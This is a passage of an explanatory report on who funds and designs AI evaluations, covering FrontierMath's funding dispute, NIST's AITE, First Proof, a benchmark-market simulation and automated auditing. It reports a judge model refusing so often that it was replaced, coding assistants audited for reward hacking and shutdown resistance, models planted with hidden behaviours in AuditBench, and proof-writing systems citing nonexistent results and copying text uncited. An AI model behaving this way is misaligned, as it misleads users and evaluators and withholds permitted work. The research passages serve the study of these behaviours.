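Three funders with different lists cover nine risks, while the pool covers six. However, three of the nine have only one study each, so there is no second result to check the first against. The pool's additional studies of each risk may be worth more if a single bad study of biological weapons could let a dangerous model through, but covering more risks is worth more if most experts have overlooked the most serious danger.

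The last row shows that adding funders achieves nothing if they all use the same list, so the number of separate lists matters more than the number of funders. Funders in this field could easily end up with the same list, because they read one another's calls and consult many of the same experts. A single pool with a broad list could cover more risks than three foundations that all worry about biology.

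Having several funders also brings back some of the problems that a pool solves. If one of them is a developer, it can still choose a lenient evaluator for the work it funds. Each funder may assume that another has covered an unfashionable risk. An evaluator with three funders has to write three applications and three kinds of report, which is a heavy burden for a group of ten people. A regulator who wants to compare two models may find that different funders paid for different tests of each.

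One office could handle payment while several other bodies choose which risks to study. The office would collect the money, set fair fees, assign qualified evaluators and arrange repeat tests, but it would have no say in which risks are chosen. Developers might control a quarter of the budget, with the rest divided among, for example, a security agency, a public health body and a group of consumer organisations. Each would write its own list of risks, and none could veto another's. A developer could then influence a quarter of the questions but not the choice of evaluators.

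One weak point of this arrangement is the choice of bodies. A government that dislikes research on discrimination could leave out anyone likely to ask for it. Some of the money would also go to poor ideas, since a consumer group may know little about how to test a model. The office's staff could help with method, but they could then also steer the questions, as funders' experts can when they help applicants revise a proposal.

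Regulators would still need some results they can compare across models. The bodies could agree on a small common set of tests for every model, much as arthritis researchers agreed on a minimum set of outcomes, and spend the rest of their budgets separately. Outsiders could check whether the separation was real by counting the risks that appear on only one body's list. If there were none after a few years, the bodies would in effect share one risk taxonomy, despite having separate boards.

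## Tasks written independently of the funder or of its categories

Even if several bodies write their own lists of risks, someone still has to turn each list into tasks. People often confuse two safeguards here. With *independent authorship*, someone other than the funder writes, owns and guards the tasks. A *taxonomy-agnostic task* is one its author chose without reference to any list of risk categories, although researchers can sort the results into categories afterwards.

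Independence from the funder and independence from its categories can exist separately. An outside group might write a hacking test and keep it secret from everyone, yet fit it exactly to a funder's definition of cyber risk. A developer might randomly sample its users' conversations without using any list of risk categories, but still control every conversation in the sample.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in models' training data. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while Epoch reported scores below 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4. The public learned of OpenAI's funding the same day. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking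 scandal*, reports that an Epoch contractor then complained that contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It could read the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still finishing. A holdout set is a group of test items that the evaluator keeps from the developer of the model.
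- Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI agreed in time for the o3 announcement.

The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch admits that many of them didn't know and that it should have told them systematically. In its defence, it says a benchmark of this size needs a lot of money and that it had approached several possible funders. Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

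The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and asked how much the company had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objects to the holdout set because OpenAI would receive the 50 problem statements and could hire mathematicians to solve them, while rival developers would see nothing. OpenAI could have done this, but Romer's argument isn't evidence that it did. Even if a developer that holds the test keeps a promise not to train on the problems, it has an advantage, because it can run the test on every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score.

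Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test on the holdout set (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Romer predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment. Epoch published its own results in April 2025, and Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 did worse than OpenAI had originally stated. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since a released model can differ from the one in a demonstration and may get less computing time.

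The arrangement changed for Tier 4, a later set of 50 harder problems, two of them public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. This answers Romer's objection and makes it possible to check whether access helped OpenAI. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved eight of the private problems at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 it had (11%). If OpenAI had gained much from its access, the model should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI had seen. Eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the check does not cover o3.

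In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which left 338. Problems this hard would contain mistakes in any case, but keeping the questions private probably makes the mistakes last longer, because few outsiders can check them.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of that benchmark. Epoch alone owns a newer set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. Working mathematicians propose problems that nobody has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. A computer program checks each answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that anyone may buy access to these programs, though only OpenAI had done so at launch. OpenAI is a customer with no control over the problems. If a company buys access to a checker and one of its thousands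 of attempts passes, it will usually still have found something new.

The FrontierMath dispute was about who owned the mathematics problems and who had access to them. OpenAI bought the problems, but no risk list determined their topics. The case therefore helps show how a funder could gain an advantage in the results, but it has little bearing on which risks evaluators measure. Similar terms in a contract for a hacking test would matter more, because the developer could prepare for the test used to decide whether its model needs stronger safeguards.

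### Outside data and open calls

In July, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which outside organisations write the tests and NIST runs them. A *data provider* submits a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and *model providers* submit their models. NIST keeps the data from the model providers, runs every model under the same conditions and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. The data provider learns how well leading models do its work without having to organise a test.

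NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme began with results from a single model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, but for now it warns users in its *FAQs* not to expect a model to perform similarly on new tasks.

Organisations can offer a dataset without sharing NIST's view of AI risk, so the programme could in principle accept a test of emotional dependence or discrimination. It protects the data very well, but nothing in its design requires anyone to submit a test of harm, and it will attract organisations that want AI to do something for them. NIST also chooses the early data providers partly by how easy their tests would be to add, which favours tests with simple scoring. Testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take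 part.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, relies on an open call for problems. Part of the motive was distrust of companies that test their own products. Daniel Spielman, one of the mathematicians involved, told Scientific American that research papers by AI companies' own staff come across as "a bit of an advertisement". For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked mathematicians for problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. Each contributor wrote a solution of at most eight pages and promised not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026.

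The organisers ran all the tests themselves. They gave each system ten problems and 24 hours, with no human help, then replaced the systems' names with animal names. Thirty specialists graded the solutions as a journal reviews papers. The best system was ProofCouncil, which an academic team had built around commercial models. It solved six problems, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that by October ProofCouncil had solved nine out of ten in a third round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven.

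Anthropic and OpenAI also helped pay for First Proof through unrestricted donations, which the organisers spent on creating problems and grading solutions but not on paying their own board. OpenAI competed in it, but had not bought the problems or early access to them.

| Programme | Who writes the tasks | Who controls them | What developers see in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, original set | Mathematicians working for Epoch AI | OpenAI owns them and Epoch runs the tests | OpenAI sees every problem and most solutions |
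| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Mathematicians who propose them | Epoch | The problems, plus the checking programs if they pay |
| AITE | Outside data providers | NIST | The type of task but not the data |
| First Proof, second round | Mathematicians who answer a call | First Proof | Nothing |

Independent authors can still choose tasks based on how existing models perform. Abouzaid and colleagues tried each candidate problem on several leading models before the test, and none of those models solved any of the ten that went into the benchmark. This kept the test from being too easy. A score of six out of ten therefore measures performance on problems that similar models had already failed to solve, and tells us less about performance on ordinary mathematical work.

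### A simulated market with private holdouts

A secret test should be harder to game than a public one. Measuring how secrecy affects a whole market would require many benchmarks that switched from public to private while everything else stayed the same, and no such natural experiment exists. Dave and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, built a simulation instead. It includes six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, several kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. Depending on the run, either language models or simple rules make the strategic decisions for the developers, the regulator and the investors.

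Each developer has a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark's score and a customer's satisfaction are both weighted averages of those abilities, but with different weights. The *gap* is the published score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark. A positive gap means that the score overstates what those customers get.

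Over 40 simulated months, developers put money into whatever seemed to raise their scores. In the runs with language models, when all 13 benchmarks switched from public to private, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three. Those three tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and the gap widened on them in every such run.

The explanation lies in how the simulation represents secrecy. A private version of a test has slightly different weights from the public one, as if its questions drew on a slightly different mix of abilities. The change in score is then

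Δ = *c* · (*w*ʰ − *w*ᵖ)

where *c* is the list of the developer's abilities, *w*ʰ the private weights and *w*ᵖ the public ones. In this invented example, a developer scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge, and the private version of each test weights the two equally.

| Benchmark | Public weights | Public score | Private score | Satisfaction | Gap when public | Gap when private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
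| Clinical | 65% knowledge, 35% reasoning | 60.5 | 65 | 55 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Logic | 35% knowledge, 65% reasoning | 69.5 | 65 | 60 | 9.5 | 5 |

Making the clinical test private makes its score more misleading, because the private version gives more credit for reasoning, which the developer already does well. When Dave and colleagues kept the scoring weights the same and changed only whether the test was private, no consistent pattern remained, and each gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly as chance would predict.

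The simulation can supply hypotheses about real markets but can't test them. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmark weights, the direction in which the private ones differ and the formula for satisfaction, and every gap depends on those choices. When the gaps are measured against only the customers who care most about safety, those for four of the 13 benchmarks switch from narrowing to widening or the reverse. Adding a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set stops the clinical and legal gaps from widening in the rule-based runs. Dave and colleagues describe their model as a "laboratory, not a crystal ball" and don't claim that any real benchmark behaves this way.

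The simulation also leaves out the funders of evaluations. Its funders invest in AI developers, and it mentions sponsorship of benchmarks only as an idea for later work. The hypothesis it suggests is still worth checking, and an evaluator could do so by comparing the public and private halves of a real benchmark to see whether they reward the same abilities. If they don't, a lower score on the private half may have nothing to do with cheating.

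### Sampling real work

A secret, independently owned test can still measure exactly what a funder's list asks for. Taxonomy-agnostic tasks are an attempt to avoid that, and researchers can build them in at least three ways. One is to take a sample of what people really do with AI:

1. Define the pool, such as all conversations with a chatbot in March, and remove personal details.
2. Draw a random sample, so that nobody picks conversations because they look worrying.
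3. Give the same requests to the model under test.
4. Ask reviewers to describe anything wrong with each answer in their own words.
5. Group the descriptions, and only then compare the groups with a funder's list.

Suppose reviewers working without the funder's categories find 200 problems in 5,000 chatbot answers, and 150 of those problems fit the categories. The other 50 might include answers that discourage lonely users from seeing friends. Reviewers who had started with the categories might have marked those answers as fine.

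Mathematics evaluations use both selected and randomly sampled problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems, selected in advance because a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. It showed that an AI system can solve such problems without help, on a budget of $300 each. Selected problems show what AI can achieve on questions that mathematicians care about, but not how often it succeeds on typical ones. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) measures this by testing models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers, to capture mathematics "in the wild".

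First Proof's problems also came from real research, although the organisers didn't draw them at random. Its referees had to judge whether each proof was correct, but they also wrote free comments, which later showed several patterns. The systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some cited papers for results that those papers don't contain. Several solutions to one problem copied phrases, terms and even labels from an earlier paper without citing it, which would count as plagiarism if a human author did it. FrontierMath's original problems couldn't have revealed any of this, because a program checks only the final answer.

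### Searching for unexpected behaviour

Another method is to let somebody explore. Human red teamers have long done this, but their time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models as auditors. Petri, a widely used auditing tool, works like this:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of the kind of audit.
2. An auditor model invents a situation and plays everyone in it, including the user and any software that the target model tries to operate.
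3. The target responds. The auditor can normally go back and try a different approach.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

*AuditBench* (2026) shows how broad such a search can be. It ran 106 standard seed instructions three times on each model, producing about 318 transcripts per model. A judge scored them for "concerning" behaviour and for bizarre behaviour that nothing in the conversation had prompted. Another AI agent then investigated the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores. Unlike a multiple-choice test of bias, a judge looking for anything bizarre can flag behaviour that no funder has thought of.

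AuditBench uses target models with planted hidden behaviours, so the researchers know what an auditor should find. They can therefore measure how much an open search misses, at least for behaviours that someone has thought to plant.

### Rating tasks by difficulty or time

Evaluators can also describe tasks by what they demand instead of by the harm they might lead to. METR has made one version well known. It asks skilled people to do a wide range of tasks, records how long they take, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. A simple curve of this kind is

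*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the time a person needs, *h* the time horizon, and *b* a measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and *b* equal to 1, the model completes about 89% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 17% of forty-hour tasks.

METR reported in 2025 that the time horizon of leading models on software tasks, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Such a trend is often hard to see in individual benchmarks, because each one soon becomes too easy. A government worried about a particular cyberattack could estimate how long it would take an expert and compare that with the horizon, even if METR had never considered that attack.

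A related approach rates each task from 0 to 5 on the general abilities it requires, such as planning, memory or specialist knowledge. If a model usually succeeds at tasks rated 3 for planning and fails at those rated 4, evaluators can use a new task's ratings to roughly predict whether the model will succeed at it. A tax problem and a laboratory problem might have similar ratings.

The time a task takes a person is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a machine. First Proof asked its authors how long their problems had taken them, and the answers didn't predict well how AI systems would do. One problem, about equations with random noise, took three mathematicians four to five weeks, and an AI system solved it by a new method. Another, in geometry, took its author about two weeks at a third of normal working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A third could take a person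 years, but a good graduate student who knew a particular paper could solve it quickly. Three systems solved it by adapting that paper. The time a task takes depends on what the person already knows, and models have read far more than any person.

### Whether any task is free of categories

Critics can fairly object to these methods that somebody always chooses the pool, the scorer and the labels, so categories enter even without an official list. Each method provides some support for this objection.

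An automated search starts from seed instructions, and the people who write them decide in advance which situations are worth exploring. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with the 181 seed instructions that came with the second version of Petri, removed 32 that didn't suit its purpose and sampled 50 of the rest. *AuditBench* relies on a judge model's assessment of what is concerning, and a scoring rule can change a result as much as any other part of a test. A rating system for planning, memory and knowledge is also a list of categories, but of abilities rather than harms.

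Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, show that an automated search can be sensitive to the material its auditor is given. They used Petri to look for three behaviours in coding assistants, in four combinations of auditor and target, with 20 audits for most settings. The judges scored each behaviour from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration cut the average score for reward hacking from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two combinations scored close to the minimum with or without the codebase.

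Transcripts of the target's earlier performance on a related benchmark had the opposite effect, raising the reward hacking score in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Slater and colleagues then gave the auditor only the benchmark's one-paragraph abstract and got most of the same increase. This matters because funders tend to supply just such a paragraph, explaining what to look for. However, the effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed reward hacking differently, and neither kind of material consistently changed the scores for the other two behaviours.

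A developer's list of risks can also limit an independent search through the models used as auditors and judges, even if the developer has never spoken to the people running the search. When Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for compliance with harmful instructions, OpenAI's safeguards blocked many of the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, and the researchers had to leave that auditor out of the analysis. Their first choice of judge, a Claude model, refused so often that they replaced it.

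Ease of scoring causes a different problem, because it can lead separate groups to leave out the same thing. Epoch includes an open problem only if a computer can check the answer, and it acknowledges that this favours combinatorics and number theory. *FrontierMath Erdős* and First Proof both test whether AI can solve a problem someone else has posed. Neither measures the ability to find the right question, though both say this is an important part of mathematics. They leave it out because it is hard to test, not because of a common funder's list.

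The objection is correct, but the methods can still be useful. A random sample of conversations and a funder's risk list both have blind spots, but the sample can reveal risks the list misses if those blind spots differ. Researchers can investigate whether they do by changing one choice at a time, such as drawing from a different pool, using a judge from another developer, or having two teams group the same findings without seeing the funder's list. They can also count the findings that fit none of the funder's categories. If there are never any, the list may be complete, or the scorer may be unable to recognise anything outside it. Planting a harmless but odd behaviour in a model, in the spirit of *AuditBench*, and checking whether the scorer flags it would help distinguish these explanations.

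### What these methods cost

Results that aren't sorted into risk categories are harder to use, because no framework specifies how a developer should respond if reviewers find something strange in 1% of answers. Much of this work would fail the French institute's test of decision-relevance. A time horizon is easier to attach to a threshold, but a model that can do a week of software work might write an accounting system or a computer worm, so someone still has to work out what harm a given time horizon could lead to.

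Severe harms also rarely appear in ordinary use. If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 conversations | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 30 million |

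A person would need 5,000 hours to read 300,000 conversations at one minute each. An AI model could read them much faster, but it would need instructions on what to look for, and those instructions reintroduce categories. Searching helps with rare behaviour because an auditor can create the situation that provokes it. Even so, Slater and colleagues dropped resistance to being shut down from their main study because it hardly ever occurred in their pilot runs.

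Expert reading is also expensive in the other methods. First Proof needed 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions to ten problems. It had to raise money to thank them, and some of the money came from the companies whose systems it might test.

An outside evaluator who samples real use to escape a developer's categories still depends on the developer for data, because the developer holds the conversations and users have not agreed to let strangers read them. The developer can decide which users, products and months to include. Volunteers could donate their conversations to an independent pool, but they may use AI differently from everyone else, and anyone planning an attack is unlikely to take part. To test for that kind of use, evaluators still have to write the dangerous requests themselves, starting from somebody's idea of what could go wrong.
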